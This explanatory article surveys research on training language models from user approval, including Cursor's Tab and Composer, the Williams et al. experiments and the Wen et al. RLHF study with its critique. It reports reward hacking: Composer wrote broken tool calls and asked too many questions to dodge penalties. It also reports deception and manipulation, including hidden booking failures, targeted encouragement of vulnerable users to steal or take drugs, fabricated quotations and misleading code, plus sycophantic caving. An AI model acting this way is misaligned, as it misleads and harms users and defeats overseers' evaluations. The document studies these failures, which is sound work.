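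Even code that people keep may be faulty. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands. Only 59.4 per cent of the agents' code ended up in commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history. The share was 65.0 per cent in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the committed code, and 55.9 per cent where the agent and the developer both contributed.

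Code survived most often in the vibe-coded sessions, but Semgrep, a program that scans code for security flaws, also found the most new problems there. It found 0.47 per 1,000 committed lines, compared with 0.15 in the shared sessions and 0.12 where people wrote all the committed code. Baumann and colleagues note that more code may survive in vibe coding because users examine it less. A reward for surviving code would give an insecure line the same credit as a sound one if both survived. The developers chose how to work, so differences between projects may explain part of the gap in security problems, and scanners raise false alarms.

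*When to Show a Suggestion* (2023) used data from 535 programmers to predict which code suggestions they would accept, so that the software could hide the rest. It found that using acceptance as the reward for deciding which suggestions to show can lower their quality. One plausible reason is that a closing bracket is easier to accept than a new function, though it saves much less work.

### Cursor Tab and the decision to stay silent

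Cursor is a code editor from Anysphere. Its Tab model predicts and suggests a programmer's next change, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trained it on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. Wrong suggestions distract programmers, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing.

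In the simplified version that Jain gives, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

This average reward is positive only when p exceeds 25 per cent. A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10 per cent chance earns −0.15, so the policy does better by withholding the second. To set a different threshold t, the developer can give a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection. The arithmetic is the same as for a model that may answer "I don't know".

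Jain contrasts this with an older method in GitHub Copilot, where a separate small model scored each situation from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed no suggestion when the score was below 15 per cent. Cursor instead changed the Tab model itself. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated than the example and accounts for a suggestion's size, which should reduce the advantage of trivial completions.

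The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Jain doesn't give the original rate, but if it was 25 per cent, 1,000 suggestions under the old model would have produced 250 acceptances and 750 rejections. The new model would make 790 suggestions, with about 253 acceptances and 537 rejections. Whatever the original rate, accepted suggestions would rise by only about 1 per cent, because 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. The improvement is therefore almost entirely in fewer interruptions. The figures don't measure whether the accepted code was better.

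Each request produces one suggestion and one reaction, so GRPO has no group of answers to compare. Cursor uses a simpler method that raises the probability of a suggestion in proportion to its reward. The calculation is only valid for suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before the next training step. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

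An outside attempt to reproduce the method shows how much the signal depends on the definition of a rejection. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), the editor reports a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who stops to answer the phone would count as rejecting the suggestion. The developers of RLinf, a framework for reinforcement learning, didn't have enough real users to train on, so they had a language model score the completions instead. The average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, but that is little evidence of how well users' reactions would have worked.

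### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor extended the approach to Composer, its model for longer programming tasks, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026). Cursor normally trains Composer in simulated programming environments, but users are much harder to simulate than computers. Training on real sessions avoids having to simulate the user.

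Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from people's sessions with the current version. Cursor's software turns the users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's parameters. Cursor then runs the new version on a set of fixed tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if the results haven't clearly worsened. The cycle takes about five hours, which is short enough that most of the data comes from the version being trained. Data from earlier versions would make over-optimisation more likely, according to Jackson and colleagues.

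In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and the time users waited for replies fell by 10.3 per cent. The company reported these figures itself, without starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. If the changes are relative and 80 of every 100 edits stayed before, about 82 did afterwards. Faster replies may have made users more forgiving, so the drop in complaints isn't clear evidence of better code.

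### Two ways to avoid a bad mark

Composer needs to call software tools to read files and run commands. Cursor at first discarded any training example in which Composer had written an invalid tool call. Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded attempts never received a negative reward.

This can happen even though a discarded example never directly raises the probability of any response. Suppose a model fails a type of task 80 per cent of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. A genuine attempt earns −0.6 on average, so training makes such attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one, the broken call becomes more likely. Tab gave zero reward for doing nothing by design, but in Composer a zero reward let the model avoid work that the user had asked for. Cursor fixed the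 problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

Composer's other, less obvious hack was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never shifted back in favour of editing, and without a correction the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise how often Composer made edits, but didn't publish the new formula.

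A small penalty for each question would be one way to do this. If a kept edit scores 1, a reverted edit −1 and a question 0, asking has the higher expected reward whenever an edit has less than a 50 per cent chance of being kept. A penalty of 0.2 for each question lowers that threshold to 40 per cent. The right penalty is hard to choose because asking too few questions is also a problem. In *SWE-chat*, the agent Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns, while users corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 per cent of their prompts. With so few questions to begin with, a rise could easily have looked like progress.

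### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when training uses the whole live product, since a flaw anywhere in the data collection can be exploited. They argue that it is also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want their task done and won't accept a trick, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. The researchers also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it by definition improves the model.

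That last claim is true, but reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture what users want, as it did with Composer's own hacks. Users' displeasure then helps only if it affects the reward or someone at the company looks for it. Someone whose task ended in a broken tool call was presumably annoyed, but Cursor's software discarded the example, so the annoyance never affected training. In the case of the clarifying questions, the company credits its monitoring with the discovery.

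Users also have to notice the failure. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to label 100,000 WildChat conversations and found some kind of failure in 63 per cent. In 79 per cent of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The user's reactions clearly showed the failure in 12 per cent, and the rest were mixed. Many of these conversations ended after one answer, so there was no later message that could contain a complaint. Among conversations with several turns, the share of invisible failures was lower, but still 50 per cent.

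Programmers are better placed than most users to catch mistakes, and visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. This supports Cursor's argument for code that crashes or does the wrong thing straight away, but offers little support for it on security. In *SWE-chat*, users objected to the agent's work about equally often in every style of working, yet vibe-coded commits contained nearly four times as many security problems per line as commits written by people alone. An insecure program can run normally until someone attacks it, and code written just to pass a set of tests can seem fine until it meets an input the tests left out.

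Behavioural signals can also miss people who give up, because they may leave without objecting. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate the success of each session from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. They calculate that if 20 per cent of all sessions had been abandoned and were missing from the data, counting those sessions as zero would lower the average to 58.6.

### Learning from the next message

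A follow-up message contains more information than a click, because it can explain what was wrong. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat. About 27 per cent opened a conversation and 40 per cent made a new request. In 26.5 per cent, the user retried a request with feedback, in 4.8 per cent the user repeated one without feedback, and 1.25 per cent expressed praise. Retries with feedback were therefore about 21 times as common as praise.

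The researchers, mostly at Meta, had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite its unsatisfactory answers using the user's next message. They trained the model with DPO to prefer the rewrite to the original. The training also used a summary of each user's tastes, drawn from earlier conversations. A judge model compared the results with ChatGPT's original answers to the same users, and the model's win rate rose from 32.5 to 52.0 per cent.

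Most of this gain didn't depend on what the users had written. When the model rewrote its answers from scratch without seeing the feedback, the win rate still reached 46.3 per cent, so the users' messages account for roughly 6 of the 20 points. Filtering out poor examples mattered more. Jin and colleagues did this with reward models, and the gain on the same kind of test was 23.4 points with filtering but only 2.5 without it. Their method therefore still relies heavily on a model of what people prefer.

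They also tested reasoning, but had to simulate the users because there was no open collection of real conversations about hard problems. They took 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems and added comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on the solutions rewritten in response to these comments raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. The comments were based on human annotations of the wrong steps, so the simulated users were much better informed than a student who can't tell where a proof fails. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the value of accurate feedback than for the value of ordinary complaints.

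Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without rewrites and reward models. Their software calculates the probability p<sub>i</sub> that the model gave to each token i of its original answer, and the probability q<sub>i</sub> that it would have given the same token if it had already seen the user's next message. The token's advantage is

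$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and objects. If the objection lowers the probability of an extra word from 0.2 to 0.05, the word's advantage is log 0.25, or about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely. If the user's next message is about something else, it barely affects the word's probability, so the policy hardly changes.

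They trained four models on about 14,000 conversations selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent, and its instruction-following score rose from 83.9 to 85.0. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and programming prompts. With randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B's gains shrank to 1.4 and 0.6 points, and it lost 0.6 on the difficult prompts. Training on ordinary chats can therefore improve a model, but the gains are small and mostly in style and following instructions.

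Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't tell well-meant feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. Users' honest mistakes are also a risk. If a user wrongly insists that a correct date is false and the model tends to give in, the objection will make the model less likely to give the correct date. Training would then teach it to give the wrong date before anyone objects.

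Interpreting a follow-up is difficult even when the user is right. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which uses conversation histories to personalise answers, notes that a message may move the task forward instead of correcting the answer. Someone who writes "Now add a chart" may be happy with the text. One message can also do several things at once. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a model splits each message into parts and sorts them by whether a fully valid answer to the original request could have left them out. A factual correction is a necessary fix, so it changes the trained model's default behaviour. A request for a kitchen analogy is optional, so a separate component learns when such a refinement is useful. An unrelated request for a poem has no effect on training. This should stop one person's taste from becoming everyone's default, but the sorting model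 still has to recognise when a user's "correction" is wrong.

### When the verdict comes late

Most of Composer's users respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for several hours. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a finished result. Such long runs were still unusual in *SWE-chat*, where the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds and one in a thousand lasted longer than 55 minutes.

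Rarer feedback slows learning. If 1,000 people each review an agent's work once a minute for eight hours, they produce 480,000 judgements, but only 2,000 if they review it every four hours. Cursor already needs large batches because its reward is noisy. Its five-hour cycles would no longer suit tasks that take most of a day, since the company would replace the version that did the work before the feedback arrived.

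A late verdict is also harder to trace to its cause. A user who rejects the result of 300 commands may object to only one of them, and a method that gives every token the same advantage would discourage the other 299 as well. A developer could test the intermediate steps, but those tests would have the same weaknesses as a verifier.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how users may regain control only after an agent has begun or completed a consequential action. If an agent deletes the wrong files in the first hour of a six-hour task, the user's complaint can improve a later version of the model, but it comes too late to prevent the loss.

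## Can training for approval teach a model to deceive?

A user who asks an agent to book a flight usually sees its message but not the commands it ran. If the booking fails but the agent reports success, the user may give a thumbs-up, and training on that rating makes false reports more likely. Two experiments from 2024 tested whether training for approval can teach a model to mislead people in this way. In one, simulated users rated a chatbot's replies, and in the other, real people judged answers from models trained on stand-ins for human judgement.

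*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of deception. In behavioural deception, a model writes misleading text because training rewarded similar text. In strategic deception, the misleading text serves one of the model's goals. An invented citation is usually behavioural deception, since training rewarded fluent text that looks like a citation. Better training signals should reduce behavioural deception, but reducing strategic deception would also require limits on the model's goals and on what it knows about its situation. In both experiments, a reward made misleading text more common, but neither experiment can easily show whether the model had a goal.

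### A chatbot trained on simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model that had already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations. In each round, the chatbot held conversations of one or two turns, and a language model playing the user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on these labels with KTO, which learns from unpaired ratings. They repeated the cycle with the new version until ratings stopped rising.

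The conversations covered four settings, and in each one users had a different reason to reward a bad reply. In therapy talk, users described a temptation such as gambling, theft or drug use and rated replies highly if they supported it. In booking help, the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. In conversations about whether to do something risky, users were unsure, and those who tried it had a good experience that raised their later ratings. In political questions, users wanted the chatbot to share their opinions.

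| Setting | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Discouraged the harmful behaviour | Encouraged it and left out the dangers |
| Booking help | Mentioned the error | Hid the error, often by claiming success |
| Advice on actions | Mostly sound, with some bad advice | Played down the risks, and far more users took them |
| Political questions | Often agreed with the user | Agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

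The new behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit asked whether she could sell medicine from work and replace it once she won. The trained chatbot praised the plan, called it a temporary loan and advised her on how to avoid notice.

The booking conversations are the clearest case of deception, because the chatbot's input included the error message. Sometimes it told the user that the booking had gone through, and sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. It also learned to ask for more details as if it had never tried to book. A false confirmation earns a high rating only because users give the rating before they get to the airport and find they have no booking.

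The chatbot learned to lie without being told to. KTO can only reinforce replies that the model already writes by chance, and in most of these settings the starting model rarely wrote anything harmful. But slightly more encouraging replies got slightly better ratings, so training made them more common, and the next round could then select from replies that were more encouraging still. An earlier training method that imitated the best-rated conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, so the main cause seems to be the ratings rather than a quirk of KTO.

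### Finding the users who reward harm

Not everyone in a therapy-like conversation would reward encouragement, and many people would prefer a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of susceptible users, who rewarded encouragement, and other users, who rewarded good advice. Each user had a short profile, like the notes a chatbot with a memory might keep. The profiles suggested that the susceptible users were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

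Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give the rest appropriate advice. The researchers saw little sign that the effect would disappear if the share were even smaller. The chatbot can get the highest possible rating from both groups only by treating them differently.

A simple calculation shows when this pays. Suppose that encouraging a susceptible user earns g more rating points than good advice would, while encouraging anyone else loses l points. If p is the probability that the current user is susceptible, encouragement raises the average rating when

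$$p\,g > (1 - p)\,l, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{l}{g + l}$$

If g and l are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. When 2 per cent of users are susceptible, the odds against a given user being susceptible are 49 to 1 before the model sees any clue. Encouragement is therefore worthwhile only if the clue is more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among the others. A profile that describes the user as gullible easily meets that standard if other users' profiles never contain such a description.

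The chatbot can also use clues that have nothing to do with weakness. In a follow-up experiment with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the profiles differed only in favourite colour. The chatbot learned that users who liked red rewarded encouragement and users who liked blue did not. It learned this faster than it had learned from gullibility, possibly because the word "gullible" made the safety-trained model more careful at first. In another follow-up, the researchers removed the profiles, and the chatbot picked up differences in what the users wrote. When those differences were subtle, it had difficulty telling the users apart after one message but not after two.

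The chatbot was less accurate at telling susceptible users from others when both kinds began with identical profiles and messages and differed only in their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others. Clues this weak might not be enough when only 2 per cent of users are susceptible. A clue 3.75 times as common among susceptible users, the ratio of those two rates, would raise the probability that a user is susceptible from 2 per cent to only about 7 per cent. The result for the 2 per cent population probably depends on the clear clues in the profiles, and a chatbot that remembers its users may have similar clues.

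Paid annotators are less exposed than users to deception tailored to them. The model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only the tricks that work on annotators in general. A user who rates a chatbot has often just told it about their worries, habits and opinions.

### Safety data and model judges

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to keep training on user ratings while preventing the harm. They first mixed ordinary safety training into every round, using two public datasets of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies. This had little effect on harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the training examples. The chatbot probably learned from the safety data how to answer typical dangerous requests, while the ratings still rewarded encouragement in conversations that looked quite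 different.

The second method used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer list of principles, and a harm score from 1 to 5, removing everything scored above 2. They also tried keeping the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, and did so more than the safety data did, but none of the four versions was consistently the best.

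In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking. This was harder for the judge to recognise as deceptive, even though it could see the error message and had been told that the user couldn't and that hiding an error counted as deception. Users would have discovered the original lie when they tried to use the ticket, but someone who has decided not to travel may never learn that the booking failed.

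Filtering failed for a different reason in the therapy and political settings. The judge worked well there, removing a large share of the conversations, and those it let through were much less harmful than the chatbot's typical output. But the chatbot still learned to be clearly harmful from these borderline conversations. A reply that is slightly too supportive of a gambler may pass as harmless, and if training reinforces many such replies, the chatbot can become much more harmful than the examples it learned from.

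### What the standard tests missed

The researchers gave the trained models three public tests. The first adds a user's opinion, such as a belief in a wrong answer, to 1,070 quiz questions and measures how much the model's accuracy changes. In the second, the model gives feedback on 210 poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, and the test measures whether the feedback becomes kinder when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. The third measures how toxic the model's completions of 400 unfinished sentences are.

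Even models trained only with susceptible users often scored about the same as the original model. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, there was no difference. Adding safety data made the models look safer on these tests, although it hardly changed how they behaved in therapy conversations. A developer who relied on the scores could have concluded that the mitigation had worked.

The scores stayed flat even though the habits spread beyond the conversations used in training. The models behaved the same way on topics left out of training, and sometimes in a different setting. For example, the model trained to advise on risky actions consistently lied about bookings, which it had not been trained to handle. A quiz question involves no gambler or failed booking, so it gives the model little occasion to show these habits.

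A model judge could detect the open encouragement in the therapy setting if it read conversations like those used in training, but it was much less reliable at detecting subtle steering. Only the developer can easily run this kind of check, because outsiders don't have the training conversations. An average would also hide the problem. If the chatbot harms the 2 per cent of users who are susceptible and nobody else, 98 per cent of its conversations look fine.

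### Reasons that fit the reward

The chatbot had written no chain of thought during this training. The researchers later took a model trained with a user population that was 10 per cent susceptible and asked it to reason in a private scratchpad before replying. One test user was a restaurant owner who had gone three days without methamphetamine and was so exhausted that he feared losing his job. When his profile showed that he depended on the chatbot, the model planned in its scratchpad to support his drug use and avoid mentioning the consequences, partly to keep him coming back. It then told him to take the drug. When the profile described him as willing to examine what his addiction was doing to his family, the model behaved safely.

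When asked directly, the same model answered that recommending drug use was never excusable. But in its scratchpad, it almost never used that principle to correct a harmful plan. It usually claimed that the harmful advice was for the user's own good, and sometimes misread the user's situation to support that claim. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human tendency to find reasons for what one already wants to do.

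The scratchpads are the closest the experiment comes to evidence of strategic deception, but they are hard to interpret. A model's written reasons may not be what produced its answer. The researchers also used what they call a very extreme prompt, telling the model to keep asking why it had each goal until it reached the root of its motivation. The reasoning was vague with milder prompts. Asking a model for deep motives is likely to produce text about them whether or not it has any. It is safer to conclude that training on ratings alone changed the reasoning as well as the replies, so a developer can't assume that the reasoning will expose or prevent the harm. In the booking setting, the scratchpad stopped the chatbot from making up booking details, but the chatbot still didn't mention the error.

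### How artificial was the experiment?

No real users took part. A language model simulated the ratings, and its simulation of a gullible person may be a caricature. The researchers also chose the settings because they expected problems there. They acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a tool to always fail or for risky choices to reliably turn out well. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, and did not estimate how often it does.

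Their main defence is the 2 per cent result. If a small minority of users is enough to teach the behaviour, it doesn't matter that most people would never reward a chatbot for encouraging theft. They also argue that some real ratings would resemble the simulated ones, since real raters have many of the same weaknesses. The booking case doesn't depend on a gullible minority, because users can't penalise an error they can't see. Repeatedly releasing such models to vulnerable people to test the idea would have been expensive and hard to justify ethically.

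The simulated ratings were also much more complete than real ones, since every conversation received a precise score, whereas few real users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers had tried asking the simulated users for only occasional clicks, but the models playing them did this badly. With real clicks, a model might need far more conversations to learn a habit that wins approval from 2 per cent of users, or might not learn it at all because the feedback is noisy. However, a popular chatbot does have far more conversations to learn from.

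Another difference is that the chatbot in the main runs learned almost entirely from the simulated ratings. Meta combined hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and the resulting misplaced goodbyes were much milder than encouragement to take drugs. This suggests that other rewards can limit the worst effects of training for approval. But Meta reported averages over all users and standard sets of prompts, and a chatbot that targets a small minority of users could still do well on these measures.

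A further limitation is that Llama-3-8B is an old model and was small even in 2024. The same harmful behaviour emerged in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't peculiar to Llama. The researchers expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, but when they trained over conversations of up to ten turns, harm didn't clearly increase, which they attribute to unstable training. A more capable model might be better at recognising susceptible users, but it might also keep more of its safety training, and these experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

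Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known reports of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm involve some of the few platforms publicly known to train on users' feedback. One user wanted to kill the Queen, and another died by suicide. These cases suggest a link, but they don't show that the training caused the chatbots' behavior, because companion apps also attract lonely users and may have had weaker safeguards.

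### When real people judged the answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers whose correctness was already known, so they could measure approval and correctness on the same answers. This is rarely possible with ordinary chat. They compared each model before and after reinforcement learning and didn't tell the evaluators which version had written an answer.

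One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other task used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

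The researchers used PPO to train the models, which had about 7 billion parameters. For the questions about passages, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions and the other on people's votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program.

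| | Passages, specialised reward | Passages, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. With the specialised reward, evaluators would have accepted about 21 of every 50 wrong answers before training and 33 afterwards. Their overall error rate of 58.5 per cent was worse than chance. A developer who saw only the rise in approval would have concluded that all three models had improved.

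The evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, even though they were no less careful. They used the full three minutes on the passages both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The increase in mistakes was also widespread, affecting between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the task.

After training, the models were better at defending wrong answers. Their earlier arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited evidence that made no sense. The later arguments were more consistent, and the invented evidence was more convincing. For a question about academic publishing, the trained model made up quotations with detailed economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated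 logic. One passed every test that its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the tests in APPS. The program that the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58.3 per cent, but the evaluator easily found its mistake.

In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, rewarding only right answers or programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators were fooled much less often than after the original training. The arguments about passages became less persuasive, probably because the reward depended only on the chosen answer. Reinforcement learning alone didn't produce the harm, which suggests that the imperfect rewards did. However, the original programming reward was a weak correctness check that required programs to pass only two easy tests. The programming results show that such a reward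 can teach a model to write wrong programs that people accept, so they are evidence about the risks of weak correctness checks as much as the risks of training for approval.

### The missing passages

Wen and colleagues presented their set-up as standard practice, which made the results more worrying than those of experiments with deliberately flawed rewards. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the set-up was standard. They examined the code and found that neither reward model was given the passage when it scored an answer. Without it, a reward model has no good way to tell whether an argument is true, so it can only reward arguments that sound right. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward models' inputs without the passage, but the paper doesn't discuss the omission.

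The policy was also missing information, because the software cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens during training. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it classed 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened ones as no longer containing enough to settle the question. When they repeated the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question. Rewarding a model for sounding right when it can't find the answer teaches it little except how to bluff.

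They then trained a newer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using the Chatbot Arena type of reward. Both the policy and the reward model were given the full passage, and the policy reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original set-up it had gone from about 52 to about 50. A reward learned from human preferences can therefore improve correctness considerably when the reward model has access to the evidence.

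This objection is serious but not conclusive. When Chandna and colleagues removed the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the new prompts must therefore explain part of the difference, so their claim that the missing information was entirely responsible is too strong. Their test for reward hacking also requires accuracy to fall, whereas the original study mainly found that approval rose while accuracy stayed roughly level. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain with the specialised reward.

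They also didn't retrain the programming model, though they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. If so, the model could have learned to write that way to fit the limit, and misled people as a side effect.

Wen's team replied that they had withheld the passages to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and that many developers shorten inputs because long ones are expensive to train on. They accepted that flaws in the reward were part of the design, but they still consider the deception unintended because they had never prompted, trained or rewarded the models to deceive people. The comparison with people short of time has some force, because many users do rate answers without checking the source. But the reward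 model had no access to the passage, while the study's own evaluators had three minutes with it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training with a judge that can't check the facts teaches a model to persuade, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training on human preferences does so.

The missing passages also affect whether the invented quotations should count as deception. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) lists both experiments among studies showing that training can induce manipulation or dishonesty. It separates hallucination from deception when it traces where fabricated claims come from. A model that invents a quotation from a passage it has barely seen is closer to hallucinating than the booking chatbot, which had the error message and hid it.

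The dispute also weakens some of the support for the first experiment. Williams and colleagues had cited Wen's evaluators as evidence that real people can be misled in the way their simulated users were, and Carroll, who co-led their work, is one of the critics. He and his co-authors accept that rewarding human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. GPT-4o's sycophancy is the obvious example. Their doubts are about paid annotators, who can be given the source, more time and a clear instruction to check, which users who click a thumbs-up usually don't have.

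## Does reasoning before answering protect against flattery?

Reasoning before answering may reduce sycophancy by letting a model check a user's claim. For example, if a user says that 91 is a prime number and asks whether that's right, a model that answers at once may agree, while one that reasons first can try dividing by small primes, find that 91 is 7 × 13, and correct the user.

Reasoning before answering may also make flattery worse. If a user asks whether a first novel is ready for publication, the model can't calculate the answer, and it can use its chain of thought to work out what the user hopes to hear and find reasons to say it. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) gives an example of reasoning that led a model to go along with a user's wish, though it involves a risky request and not flattery. The request was for a plan to buy GameStop shares with borrowed money while ignoring the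 risks. The small model Qwen3-4B refused with reasoning switched off, but persuaded itself to help when reasoning was on.

The reward should affect whether reasoning protects against flattery, since a correctness reward reinforces reasoning that ends in the right answer, while an approval reward reinforces reasoning that ends in an answer the user likes.

### Why comparing products doesn't settle it

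In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) compared nine reasoning models with GPT-4o. They asked 700 multiple-choice questions and challenged each correct answer eight times without offering new evidence. The challenges ranged from "Are you sure?" to insults, claims of expertise and suggestions of a particular wrong answer. Across the eight rounds, GPT-4o was right 91.3 per cent of the time. Seven reasoning models scored between 95 and 99 per cent, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.9 and Claude 4.5 scored 86.3.

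The reasoning models differed more from each other than most of them did from GPT-4o. Claude 4.5 first answered 664 questions correctly, but gave up the correct answer at least once on 347 of them (52 per cent). OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B did so on 30 of 621 (5 per cent). Both models can reason, so something else must explain most of the gap.

These products also differ in size, training data, fine-tuning and rewards. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy, so if a later GPT model avoids sycophancy, that reward may explain it more than reasoning does. The same problem affects OpenAI's own scores for GPT-5, in which the reasoning model was slightly less sycophantic than the fast one, because the two are different models.

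### Switching reasoning on and off

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), by the same three researchers, is a cleaner test because it compares one model, Qwen3-32B, with its chain of thought switched on and off. The researchers again followed each question with eight rounds of pushback. On general-knowledge questions with four options, the model abandoned a correct answer 30.1 per cent of the time without reasoning and 12.0 per cent with it. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test whose questions mostly have ten options, the rate fell from 37.1 to 17.5 per cent.

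Reasoning helped this model resist pressure, cutting the rate by more than half on both tests. The parameters were the same throughout, so differences in training can't explain the result. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether training a model to reason makes it more or less sycophantic.

In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when the prompt suggests a wrong answer. They added either "I think the answer might be" and a wrong option, or a claim that a Stanford professor favoured that option. Each of six models answered once directly and once after an instruction to reason step by step. The table shows how often a model switched to the suggested answer on questions it had answered correctly without the suggestion.

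| Model | User's suggestion, direct | User's suggestion, reasoning | Professor's suggestion, direct | Professor's suggestion, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
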